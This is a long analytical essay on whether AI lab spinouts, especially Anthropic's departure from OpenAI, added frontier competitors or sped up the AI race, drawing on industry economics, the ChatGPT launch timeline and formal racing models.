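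The same anonymous researcher suggested that OpenAI hired the founders partly to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising, but this is only a guess. If that was the plan, it doesn't seem to have worked very well. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported in September that investors were discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion, up from $12 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, puts the round at $5 billion to $6 billion, though half of that would come from Nvidia, which sells the company chips.

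Other spinouts have also lost founders. Meta tried to buy SSI, failed, and then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross. Verdict reports that H Company, a Paris startup founded by former DeepMind employees, raised $220 million in 2024 and lost three of its five founders, who cited "operational differences".

In an acquihire, a large company hires most of a start-up's important people at once and licenses its technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024, Amazon with Adept (a start-up building agents that operate software), and Google with Character.AI. All three start-ups survived, but Adept and Character.AI stopped developing their own large models, and Inflection turned to selling services to businesses.

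Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021, founded Character.AI, and later returned to Google with about 30 researchers. Shazeer then became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, so in his case the spinout ended up strengthening Google.

### Why Anthropic got there

Anthropic's founders knew how to build GPT-3, but their experience can't fully explain why Anthropic became a frontier competitor. Thinking Machines had OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as its chief scientist, and SSI had Sutskever. Either team would have looked at least as strong as Anthropic's to an investor in 2021.

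The early start probably mattered more. Anthropic's first two funding rounds, $704 million in all, would have covered OpenAI's computing costs for GPT-3 about 14 times over, by Ben Cottier's estimate. Thinking Machines' $2 billion first round would pay for only a handful of frontier models at the prices Axios gives for 2025, even if the company spent nothing on wages. Researchers were also cheaper to hire in 2021, and Meta was not yet offering them hundreds of millions of dollars to join it.

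Anthropic also got much of its early money from people who worried about AI. About $500 million of its second round came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that takes the risks of AI seriously. Ordinary investors had little interest in an expensive lab with no product in early 2022, so it is doubtful that another start-up could have raised as much. This makes it less likely that another company would have taken Anthropic's place in those years.

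After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic needed far more money than any such donor could supply. Google first invested in early 2023 and later added billions. Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September and doubled its commitment the following year. Axios reports that by November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia had announced another $15 billion in investment, and Anthropic expected to reach annualized revenue of $9 billion.

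Amazon and Google also became Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs its models largely on chips they design, Trainium and TPUs respectively, so a good part of their investment returns to them as payment for computing. This let Anthropic get around the shortage of Nvidia chips that held back other start-ups. It also gave Amazon and Google a demanding customer that could help them improve their chips and persuade others to use them.

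### Would the cloud companies have built their own?

Whether the deals added a contender depends on what Amazon and Google would otherwise have done with the money. The deals added one if the companies had no good team of their own to fund, but only changed which lab competed if the companies would have built an equally strong lab themselves.

Google already had its own frontier lab and kept building Gemini while it invested in Anthropic, so its investment helped create a rival that it would not have created in-house. Google might otherwise have spent the money on Gemini, but lack of money was never its main problem.

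It is harder to judge whether Amazon would have become a frontier competitor without Anthropic. In 2023 it had data centres, chips and cash, but no model near the top. It built the Titan and then the Nova models and hired Adept's leaders, yet in November 2026 no Amazon model appeared on the chart of 16 makers. This suggests that Amazon lacked a frontier team and that Anthropic supplied one. But Amazon could get by with a modest effort because it had Anthropic. Without Anthropic, it would have had more reason to spend heavily on its own lab.

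Meta gives some idea of how that could have gone. It had no partner at the frontier, spent enormous sums on its own models and made some of the highest pay offers in the industry. In October 2026 it had no model among the top six. Amazon might have done better, but Meta's example suggests that money and determination don't reliably produce a contender, even at one of the world's largest companies.

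Amazon could also have backed another company, but in 2023 OpenAI was tied to Microsoft's cloud and the other start-ups were weaker than Anthropic. Amazon's money in 2023 and 2024 therefore most likely did create an extra contender. OpenAI later became free to use other suppliers, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in it. If Anthropic had not existed, some of the later money might have made OpenAI bigger instead.

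### The merger that was not to be

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to reuniting in November 2023. OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday the 17th. The following Monday, The Information reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Reuters, citing two people who knew of the talks, then reported the same and added that Amodei had declined both offers.

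Sutskever, who was on the board, confirmed much of this when he testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025. He recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and a call about it between the board and Anthropic's leaders. He said that he had been very unhappy with the idea, that other directors were more supportive, and that it failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. There is good evidence that the talks took place, but weaker evidence for press reports that the board began them, because Sutskever did not know which side had contacted the other first.

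The companies' investors may have been an obstacle. Amazon had agreed to invest in Anthropic only two months earlier, and Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI and, according to the New Yorker, had the right to block any merger.

Even a completed merger between OpenAI and Anthropic might not have reduced the number of frontier competitors. Within days of Altman's firing, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. If they had gone, Amodei would have run a combined company with OpenAI's models but very few of the people who built them. Microsoft would have had a new frontier lab under Altman, and the two companies would hardly have been on better terms than OpenAI and Anthropic were.

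### Multiplied or moved?

Of the 13 companies in the table, one is clearly both a spinout and a contender, and xAI is arguably a second. The other 11 are not contenders, and at least half of them aren't trying to build the kind of general-purpose model that would make them contenders. If the table included every start-up founded by former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, the share of contenders would be much smaller.

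Spinouts usually move researchers between labs more than they multiply frontier competitors. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI after about a year at Thinking Machines, and Shazeer returned to Google after three years away. While such researchers are gone, their old lab has to work without them, and their new one usually can't put much competitive pressure on other labs. Dividing people and computing power among more labs could even slow frontier progress a little.

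There were so few contenders that one more made a large difference. Leaving aside the Chinese labs, which arose separately, only OpenAI and Google would clearly be at the frontier without Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic became the third, and by November 2026 its model ranked first. The claim that spinouts multiplied the competition is therefore true of Anthropic but of almost none of the others. Anthropic also entered when a few hundred million dollars was enough to build a model like GPT-3 several times over, an advantage no spinout of 2025 or 2026 has had.

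## What spinouts did in other industries

A sample of 13 companies with one clear contender is too small to show what a split usually does to an industry. Economists have studied larger samples in older industries, tracing the origins of hundreds of carmakers, chipmakers and laser firms. Some have also measured what happened to the companies the founders left. Their findings help us judge whether an AI spinout creates new capacity or only divides up existing capacity. If it only divides capacity, it is hard to see how it could speed up the race.

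### Fairchild and the firms that left it

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, started the first semiconductor company in what is now Silicon Valley. Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley*, calls him a brilliant scientist and an excellent judge of talent but a dysfunctional manager. Eight of his best employees disagreed with his decision to give up on silicon transistors in favour of a device he had invented himself, which proved hard to manufacture. *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2009) reports that they first tried to get Shockley replaced, then offered themselves as a team to his rivals, before deciding that another established firm might hold them back in the same way. In 1957 they founded Fairchild Semiconductor with money from a military contractor on Long Island.

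Fairchild succeeded immediately. Its engineers invented the planar process, a way of making transistors that every chipmaker eventually adopted, and developed the integrated circuit at about the same time as Texas Instruments. By 1966 the company had 13% of the market.

By then people were leaving Fairchild too. One group went to a new competitor, Rheem, in 1959 and took what Gordon Moore, one of the original eight, called the "recipes" for manufacturing. Two more groups left in 1961 to found Amelco and Signetics because Fairchild was slow to push integrated circuits, which performed poorly at first and whose sale meant competing with Fairchild's own customers. The head of production left in 1967 to rebuild National Semiconductor, Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968, and the head of marketing founded AMD in 1969. Klepper counts 24 spinouts from Fairchild. By 1975 Silicon Valley firms,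 nearly all descended from Fairchild in some way, had 43% of the market. At Intel, Moore made it extremely difficult for employees to leave and start their own companies.

Of the two parent companies, Shockley's never succeeded, and Fairchild declined until National, one of its own spinouts, bought it in 1987. But the departures were only part of the trouble. Fairchild had a distant owner that gave out few stock options, and later a French owner whose managers knew little about semiconductors. These problems would have hurt the company even if the people they drove out had stayed. OpenAI, by contrast, flourished after its split, so losing a founding team doesn't have to ruin a company.

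The semiconductor spinouts took much of their market share from vacuum tube makers and diversified electronics firms, so that share doesn't prove that splits make an industry grow. Texas Instruments had been producing silicon transistors since 1954, three years before Fairchild existed. If Fairchild's eight founders had stayed with Shockley, the world would still have had silicon transistors and probably integrated circuits, though perhaps not the planar process so soon.

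### The disagreement theory

Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, built a general theory out of histories like this one. They picture a company's strategy as a setting on a dial. There is a best setting, but nobody knows where it is, and the company loses value according to the square of its distance from it:

value = A − (best setting − chosen setting)²

Here A is the company's value with a perfect strategy. The managers receive hints about the best strategy over time and share what they learn, and the company adopts a weighted average of their opinions. In some companies one manager gets better hints than the rest, but the others can't tell, so that manager's opinion may drift away from the company's strategy. The manager leaves once the square of the gap is at least the cost of founding a firm. If founding a firm costs 10, a manager whose preferred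 strategy is 3 away from the company's will stay, since 9 is less than 10, and one who is 4 away will leave.

The theory works only if colleagues misjudge each other. Klepper and Thompson (2005) point out in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* that perfectly rational people who talk to each other can't keep disagreeing, because each would take account of what the others know until they all agreed.

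The theory fits several patterns found in most of the industries economists have studied. Better companies have more spinouts, and their spinouts do better. People are more likely to leave around the time of a takeover, especially by a company from another industry, or when a new chief executive arrives from outside. The rate of departures rises until a company is about 14 years old and then falls.

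OpenAI partly fits this pattern. It was a leading lab when Amodei's group left, and Microsoft had invested the year before. The investment gave Microsoft a veto over mergers but was not a takeover. However, OpenAI was only five years old, which is young for a company that produces spinouts.

In this theory, the people who leave have better information than those who stay, so their firms do well. Klepper and Thompson say that this result is "virtually built into the model", so we can't use the theory to judge whether Anthropic's founders were right about safety. Klepper and Thompson also deliberately ignore competition between a spinout and its parent, which matters most for a race.

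### Products the parent refused to make

The theory is more useful for its implications for output. Many founders in the histories that Klepper and Thompson collected had argued for a product at their old companies and been overruled.

| Parent | What the founders wanted | Spinout |
|---|---|---|
| Olds Motor Works | A four-cylinder car, as a compromise between its small runabout and the large cars its owners preferred | E. R. Thomas-Detroit, 1906 |
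| Fairchild | A bigger effort on integrated circuits | Amelco and Signetics, 1961 |
| Spectra-Physics | A miniature version of its helium-neon laser | Uniphase, 1981 |
| AMD | Chips with a slow, low-power design called CMOS | Cypress, 1982 |
| Candela | A smaller, cheaper dye laser | Cynosure, 1992 |

Uniphase's miniature laser led to hand-held scanners, and CMOS eventually allowed much denser chips. In such cases the engineers and the idea already existed, and the split let the engineers develop the idea.

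However, a list of prominent spinouts will make spinouts look more successful than they are, because it leaves out people who quit over a bad idea and went bankrupt. Studies that include every entrant are more reliable. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, used data on all the companies that entered the laser industry up to 1994. They found that spinouts inherit knowledge from their parent companies, and that it shapes what they are like when they start.

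Klepper traced 725 American companies that entered the car industry between 1895 and 1966, of which 145 were spinouts. None of the first 69 started in the Detroit area. Klepper (2007), *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit*, attributes the city's later dominance to four successful early firms and the many spinouts that came from them. *Scaling Production*, a paper for the Business History Conference, objects that Klepper relied mainly on how long firms survived. The objection is reasonable because a company can last for years without making many cars.

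The car industry also shows that a burst of spinouts may have little effect on the number of competitors in the long run. The United States had 272 carmakers in 1909 and nine in 1941, although output had grown enormously. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry* attributes the collapse to early entrants' strong advantages in an industry where bigger firms profited more from research. Ford, a spinout of Cadillac, had 56% of the market by 1915.

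The best evidence that a spinout can add something new comes from the hard disk drive industry. In *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004) followed drive makers from 1977 to 1997, including 40 spinouts. They scored each company every year on its technology, measured by how densely its drives stored data compared with the best on the market, and on how often it had been among the first to sell a new size of drive.

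A company that was strong at inventing things or at selling them early was more likely to lose people to a spinout. But the two effects partly cancelled out in companies with both strengths, which kept more of their people than one would otherwise expect. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unused knowledge drives employees out.

Five new sizes of disk drive appeared in those years, and spinouts introduced four of them, even though an established company had already developed the technology. The founders of Conner Peripherals, for example, came from Seagate and Miniscribe, which had developed a 3.5-inch drive and decided not to sell it. Those companies might have changed their minds later, so the spinouts may only have brought the smaller drives to market sooner, which is the effect that matters in a race.

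### What the parent loses

We have to subtract from these gains whatever the old company stops producing. Campbell and colleagues measured this loss in law firms, using payroll records covering more than ten years in ten large American states. For each employee who had left for a new firm in the last five years, the old firm's revenue per employee was $269 lower, or about $23,000 in total for an average firm of 85 people. Departures to established rivals made no significant difference. The loss was far larger, about $1 million in revenue, when the person leaving for a new firm earned between $300,000 and $5 million.

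Campbell and colleagues think this is because founders can take clients, colleagues and ways of working with them, while an established rival already has its own. But much of the damage may be clients moving from one law firm to another, with little effect on the total amount of legal business. Law firms also own little of value apart from their people's skills and contacts, whereas OpenAI kept its models, chips and deal with Microsoft when it lost skilled people.

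*Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) used patents from 1976 to 2006 to follow inventors from company to company across the whole American economy. It counted a new patenting firm as a spinout if anyone named on the firm's first patent application had previously patented at another firm, so some of the people it treated as founders may have been early employees. Spinouts made up 28% of new patenting firms but produced 53% of that group's patents. Over its lifetime, a spinout patented about 54% more than a comparable new firm that was not a spinout.

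Baslandze and Vardishvili then compared companies whose inventors had left for spinouts with companies whose inventors had moved to existing firms. Patenting fell more at the companies that lost inventors to spinouts, but the drop was temporary. In the economic model they fitted to these data, the parent company recovers over about five years.

In the same model, spinouts account for 37% of productivity growth, but removing all of them lowers growth by only 0.33 percentage points a year. If growth were 2% a year, spinouts would account for about 0.74 points of it, so more than half of their contribution would happen without them, presumably because other firms would fill part of the gap. This is the economy-wide version of the replacement entrant, and it suggests that Anthropic would be an unusual spinout if all its effects were its own doing, or if none were. However, the estimates come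 from an economic model and from patents filed long before anyone trained a model like GPT-3.

Spinouts also do considerable harm to their parent companies. If they could form without that harm, growth would be 0.22 points higher. Companies that fear losing their inventors have less reason to invest in research, which slows progress even when nobody leaves.

### California and non-compete agreements

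Many employers try to prevent spinouts with non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining or starting a competitor for some time after they leave. Florida enforces these agreements broadly, but California does not enforce them. OpenAI is in San Francisco, so Amodei and his colleagues could leave in December 2020 and start a rival immediately. A one-year ban would have kept them out of the field until the end of 2021, or perhaps persuaded some to stay.

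Baslandze and Vardishvili find that states that enforce noncompete agreements more strictly have fewer spinouts. In their model, ending enforcement would raise annual growth by 0.10 percentage points in an economy with average American rules, and by up to 0.28 points in one with rules as strict as Florida's. But other studies they review suggest a drawback to ending enforcement, since existing companies in knowledge-intensive industries invest more when the law makes it harder for staff to leave.

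Klepper's figures for chipmakers fit the idea that California law encourages spinouts. He counted the spinouts that grew large enough to appear in an industry listing. Silicon Valley companies averaged 0.068 such spinouts a year each, compared with 0.017 for companies elsewhere. Leaving out Fairchild lowers the Silicon Valley figure to 0.048, still almost three times the rate elsewhere. But Silicon Valley also had plenty of venture capital, and employees there could see former colleagues getting rich, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the law.

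### How a divided team can produce more

Suppose a company has 100 engineers who each produce one unit a year. Forty of them want to make a new product, but their managers refuse, so they leave and start their own company. Everyone at both companies gets 20% less done, because people who relied on each other no longer work together. The 60 who stay produce 48 units. If an engineer's work on the new product is worth twice as much as work on the old one, the 40 who left produce the equivalent of 64. Each company produces less than the original did, but together they produce 112 units instead of 100.

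Now suppose the 40 leave to make the same product as before. They produce 32 units, and the total falls to 80. The two companies would need another 25 engineers between them to get back to 100.

On the pace of progress, Anthropic looks more like the second case. Its founders wanted to train ever larger language models, which OpenAI had let them do with GPT-3 and went on doing with GPT-4. So unlike Conner's founders with the 3.5-inch drive, they did not bring out an idea about capabilities that their former employer was holding back.

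Two labs with similar plans can still try different methods and copy what works, which would make up for some of the lost output. But if the split sped up progress, it probably did so mainly by drawing in more people, chips and money.

### When the refused idea is caution

Anthropic's founders say OpenAI refused them a more careful and trustworthy way of building AI. If spinouts add what their parent companies wouldn't supply, a split motivated by safety should add safety work.

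*Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) points out that many people leave to carry on with something old that their employer is giving up, although most theories assume they leave to try something new. When Xerox abandoned one type of laser, for instance, some of its technical staff founded Omnichrome to keep making it. Amodei had fought to preserve OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause, and one could similarly see Anthropic as an attempt to keep the older OpenAI going.

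Omnichrome's founders could make the laser they cared about and leave Xerox's other products alone. But Anthropic's founders believed they needed frontier models to do useful safety research, so they set out to do what OpenAI was doing as well as what it had refused to do. They were also well equipped for it, as founders of spinouts usually are. Agarwal and colleagues found that only four of the 40 disk drive spinouts began with weaker technology than their parents. A split motivated by safety will therefore probably produce both some extra caution and another capable competitor, and the industrial studies don't show which has the larger effect.

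These studies measure survival, sales, revenue and patents. They don't record whether a spinout led any company to rush a product or skip a test, or whether anyone outside the industry was harmed as a result. Economists could mostly ignore such harm when the product was a disk drive. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) argues that an industry with spinouts can be perfectly efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, because employees in effect pay to learn their employer's methods, presumably by accepting lower wages. But a bargain between an AI lab and its researchers doesn't protect people outside the lab who might die if its models escape control.

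Klepper and Thompson suggest that governments might restrict non-compete agreements, because spinouts make up for bad decisions at existing firms. This makes sense when a company that develops the wrong kind of laser loses only its investors' money, but less so when each additional company could make a disastrous mistake.

The other big difference is the capital needed to start a company. AMD and the carmaker Hupp each started with very little, so a few people with a grievance and a good idea could found them. In Klepper and Thompson's theory, when founding a firm costs a lot, only severe disagreements lead to a split. Few founders of frontier AI labs can pay that cost themselves, so investors largely decide which disagreements lead to new companies. Most investors would rather fund a product the old company wouldn't sell than precautions it rejected.

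## Whether rivalry with Anthropic hastened ChatGPT

Several journalists report that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, earlier than planned, because Altman had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. No other episode comes as close to showing that the split directly affected the pace of AI development.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-3.5, an improved GPT-3 and the basis of the first ChatGPT |
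| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude and keeps it for research |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 |
| Mid-November 2022 | OpenAI's executives tell staff to release a chatbot in two weeks |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's chief executive orders a set of AI products |
| January 2023 | Microsoft expands its partnership with OpenAI, reportedly with $10 billion |
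| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, Anthropic releases Claude and Google releases its chatbot, Bard |

### The anonymous sources

Picciano (2023), in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, reprints a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, written two months after ChatGPT's launch. According to Roose, the order to release a chatbot confused some of OpenAI's staff, who had spent the year preparing GPT-4 and expected to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. But some executives worried that rivals, whom Roose did not name, would upstage them with their own chatbots. They also thought that feedback on an older model would help improve the new one. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days after the order.

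The Atlantic named Anthropic that November, in an article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, who had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. Hao's 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, gives the same account. In a June 2026 Reuters story, republished by Inside Retail, four sources said that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4, and that rumours of Anthropic's project then spurred Altman to act in mid-November.

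Everyone who blames Anthropic in these reports is anonymous. The reports also aren't fully independent, because two come from Hao and the same former employees may have talked to several reporters. By 2026 Anthropic was OpenAI's main competitor, which may have led people to remember it as the rival that mattered in 2022. But hindsight can't explain Roose's column, which reported the fear of rivals before Anthropic had a product on sale.

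### What OpenAI's leaders say

People who have spoken on the record give reasons for the launch other than rivalry with Anthropic. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman said OpenAI originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4, which he then expected to release in January. He came to think that releasing both at once would be too much, because the public would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test (holding a conversation so well that people can't tell it from a person). So he wanted to release the chat format first, with a weaker model, before the holidays.

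Brockman gave a more practical explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), saying he wanted to test the infrastructure for serving a language model before GPT-4 needed it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on an OpenAI podcast (2025) that his team wanted feedback as fast as possible and that the holidays gave them a natural deadline.

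Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* reports a less flattering account that Brockman gave in early 2023, when he called the release a last-ditch effort. Testers hadn't known what to ask the chatbot, and OpenAI's attempt to build chatbots for particular fields had failed. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a similar account from Forbes, in which Altman and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022. They revived it in November, after the specialised chatbots failed to catch on inside the company and the image generator Stable Diffusion set off a wave of excitement about AI.

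The rumour could still have mattered even if all of this is true. Most of these reasons explain why OpenAI might release a chatbot before GPT-4, but not why staff got two weeks' notice in mid-November. The holidays explain only a little of the timing, since executives could have seen them coming in September. Turley recalled that some weeks before the launch, his team had not started on the project. OpenAI's leaders also have an obvious reason not to say that gossip about former colleagues made them hurry.

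The best evidence of Altman's thinking is an email he sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which became public in Musk's lawsuit. He proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and doing it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". In the passage Willison quotes, Altman added that the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

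So six weeks before the order, Altman already saw a release as a way to get ahead of rivals. That makes the story about the rumour more believable. It also makes it seem less important that the rumour was about Anthropic, because the rival Altman named was Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. A rumour about another company's chatbot might have had the same effect.

Several chatbots besides Anthropic's already existed, and OpenAI had not hurried because of them. Google had published papers on two, Meena and LaMDA. Meta had released BlenderBot, which flopped. In November 2022 it also withdrew another language model, Galactica, after three days. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had worked on its own chat model for most of 2022 and was considering a public release. Then GPT-4 arrived, and people "forgot about chat for a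 little while".

Google was holding its chatbots back and Meta's were poor. A chatbot from Anthropic, founded by people who had built GPT-3, was likely to be good, and OpenAI had no reason to think Anthropic would hold it back. This rumour was probably one of the most alarming Altman could have heard that autumn.

Hardly anyone at OpenAI thought the launch was a big decision. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff had tried the chatbot and none of them raved about it. Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times passage in New Savanna's *Cage match in Valley 2* (2023). Because the launch seemed so minor, even a weak rumour would have been enough reason to bring it forward. The rumour probably did move the date, though nobody has confirmed this on the record.

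### How many months

If OpenAI would otherwise have held its chatbot until it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the rumour brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. If it would have released both in mid-January, when Altman expected GPT-4 to come out, ChatGPT launched about six weeks early. If OpenAI would have launched it in December anyway, because it wanted feedback and the holidays were approaching, the rumour made almost no difference.

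January deserves to be taken seriously even though GPT-4 came out in March, because ChatGPT itself may have caused some of the delay. Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (2023) reports that OpenAI moved some of ChatGPT's traffic onto its training supercomputer while long-term work on GPT-4 and other models took a back seat. Suppose we give March and January a 40% chance each and December the remaining 20%. The expected gain is then:

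0.4 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 2 months

The weights are guesses, but no reasonable choice gives much more than three months, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and planned to build a chatbot on it. This estimate assumes that the rumour mattered. If the anonymous sources have only an even chance of being right, the estimate halves.

Launching ChatGPT later, with GPT-4, would probably have caused a greater shock, and rivals would have panicked later but perhaps more intensely. Altman told Stratechery that a ChatGPT running on GPT-4 would have been a "mega, mega viral moment", and that the smaller audience for the weaker model helped OpenAI keep its service running.

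### Google, Microsoft and the investors

The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how Google reacted by changing its whole agenda in nine days. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, then had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to abandon their usual caution.

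ChatGPT's popularity prompted Google's reaction, so a launch in March would most likely have delayed that reaction until spring. The date therefore mattered a good deal for Google, and Walker's task is the clearest sign in this episode of a company giving up some caution. OpenAI's launch was hasty too. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), reported that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it had happened. But developers had already been using GPT-3.5 for months, so ChatGPT added less danger than a new and stronger model would have.

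Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI depended less on ChatGPT's release date. The Information reported in October 2022, before the release, that the two companies were in advanced talks about more funding. Microsoft also launched a version of Bing built on GPT-4 in February 2023, so its managers must have known for some time how good the model was. ChatGPT may have sped up the deal or raised the price, but it can't have been the reason the talks began.

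Other investors did respond to ChatGPT. FA Magazine's *The Year ChatGPT Changed Almost Everything* cites figures from the data company PitchBook showing that investors put more than $21 billion into generative AI start-ups in the first nine months of 2023, up from just over $5 billion in all of 2022. Even if the $21 billion includes all of Microsoft's $10 billion, the remaining $11 billion or so was invested at nearly three times the previous year's rate. A GPT-4 chatbot would presumably have set off the same increase in investment a little later.

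### Chips or ambition

Suppose ChatGPT started the race in December 2022 and would otherwise have started it in March 2023. A difference of two or three months could still be visible years later, or it could have vanished by the end of 2023, depending on what was holding the other companies back.

In the first case, a rival already owns all the chips it needs but has not decided to use them for a giant model. It needs twelve months from that decision to finish the model. If it decides in December 2022 instead of March 2023, it finishes in December 2023 instead of March 2024. If it then starts each new model as soon as the last one is done, all its later models also come three months early.

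ChatGPT's early launch would not speed up a rival that already wanted to build such a model but couldn't get chips fast enough. If the rival needed 20,000 chips and could get only 2,000 a month starting in December 2022, it would have enough after ten months regardless of when ChatGPT came out.

But the excitement may also persuade chipmakers to expand. Suppose the second company's supply doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 chips a month a year after the launch, and its next model needs 60,000 chips. With the early launch, the company has 24,000 chips after 12 months and gets the other 36,000 in nine more, so it has enough after 21 months. If the launch comes three months later, supply also doubles three months later. Counting from the early launch date, the company then has 30,000 chips after 15 months and needs another 7.5 months to get the rest, for a total of 22.5 months. Launching three months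 earlier therefore gets the company the chips it needs six weeks sooner.

Google had the chips and the models but not the will to turn them into products. OpenAI was more limited by its supply of chips. According to a leaked account described in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023), Altman told a group of developers in London in 2023 that a chip shortage was holding back the company's plans. Running ChatGPT for millions of people took chips that OpenAI could have used for research, so the early launch may even have slowed its next models slightly.

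The lasting effect on the field is therefore probably between zero and two months, mostly at Google. It could be larger only if ChatGPT's earlier release changed something other than timing, such as which companies entered the race, and there is no good evidence that it did.

OpenAI kept its enormous audience, but its technical lead did not last. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* reports that the lead had changed hands many times by November 2025. By Reuters' estimate, Anthropic took about three years to catch up, and then pulled ahead with its programming tool, Claude Code. People who worry about the pace of AI development still have reason to, because if every lab starts two months sooner, the technology arrives two months sooner even though no lab has gained a lead.

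### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Besides wanting the first Claude for safety research, Anthropic said in March 2023 that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and what the public could already use was smaller, and ChatGPT had narrowed that gap. If the reports are right, rumours about Claude hastened the release of ChatGPT, which then removed Anthropic's reason for holding Claude back.

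Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that treated Anthropic's wait as a costly and therefore believable sign of restraint. In Toner's view, the wait showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

The objection is that Anthropic's restraint failed, since its unreleased chatbot still provoked OpenAI into releasing one. OpenAI's managers evidently heard that the chatbot existed, but either did not hear that Anthropic meant to wait or did not believe it. A public promise not to go first might have calmed them. But it would have put off investors, and Altman would have had to trust people who had quit his company.

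Whether holding Claude back did any good depends on the comparison. If Anthropic had released it in August 2022, the boom might have begun three months before ChatGPT. Waiting delayed the boom relative to that scenario, even if the rumour then undid some of that delay. But compared with a world in which Anthropic never existed and nobody else's chatbot alarmed Altman, the company, without selling anything, brought the boom forward by a couple of months.

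But without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI. At Anthropic, they had a working chatbot by the spring of 2022, when OpenAI had only recently finished training the model it would use to build its own. Working together, they and OpenAI might have had a good chatbot before that summer, and Altman rather than Amodei would have decided when to release it.

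## What models of racing say about one more lab

One hurried launch is weak evidence of how an extra lab usually affects a race. Some researchers instead write labs' choices as equations, change the number of labs, and work out how the others would respond. Such a model shows which assumptions are needed to conclude that one more lab increases the danger, though it can't show what happened in 2022.

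### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. In this model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and precautions slow a team down. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the winner's AI either works or causes a disaster for everybody.

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

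Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team also runs a little more risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

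The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ and e both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 75% for four. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team loses something by cutting corners only if it wins, and it seldom wins a crowded race.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams here, since the formula depends only on their product, e × n. Three teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 33% chance of disaster, half that of three teams with an enmity of 1. So the hostility between Amodei and Altman could have affected the race, because a lab that can't bear to lose to a particular rival will take more risks to beat it.

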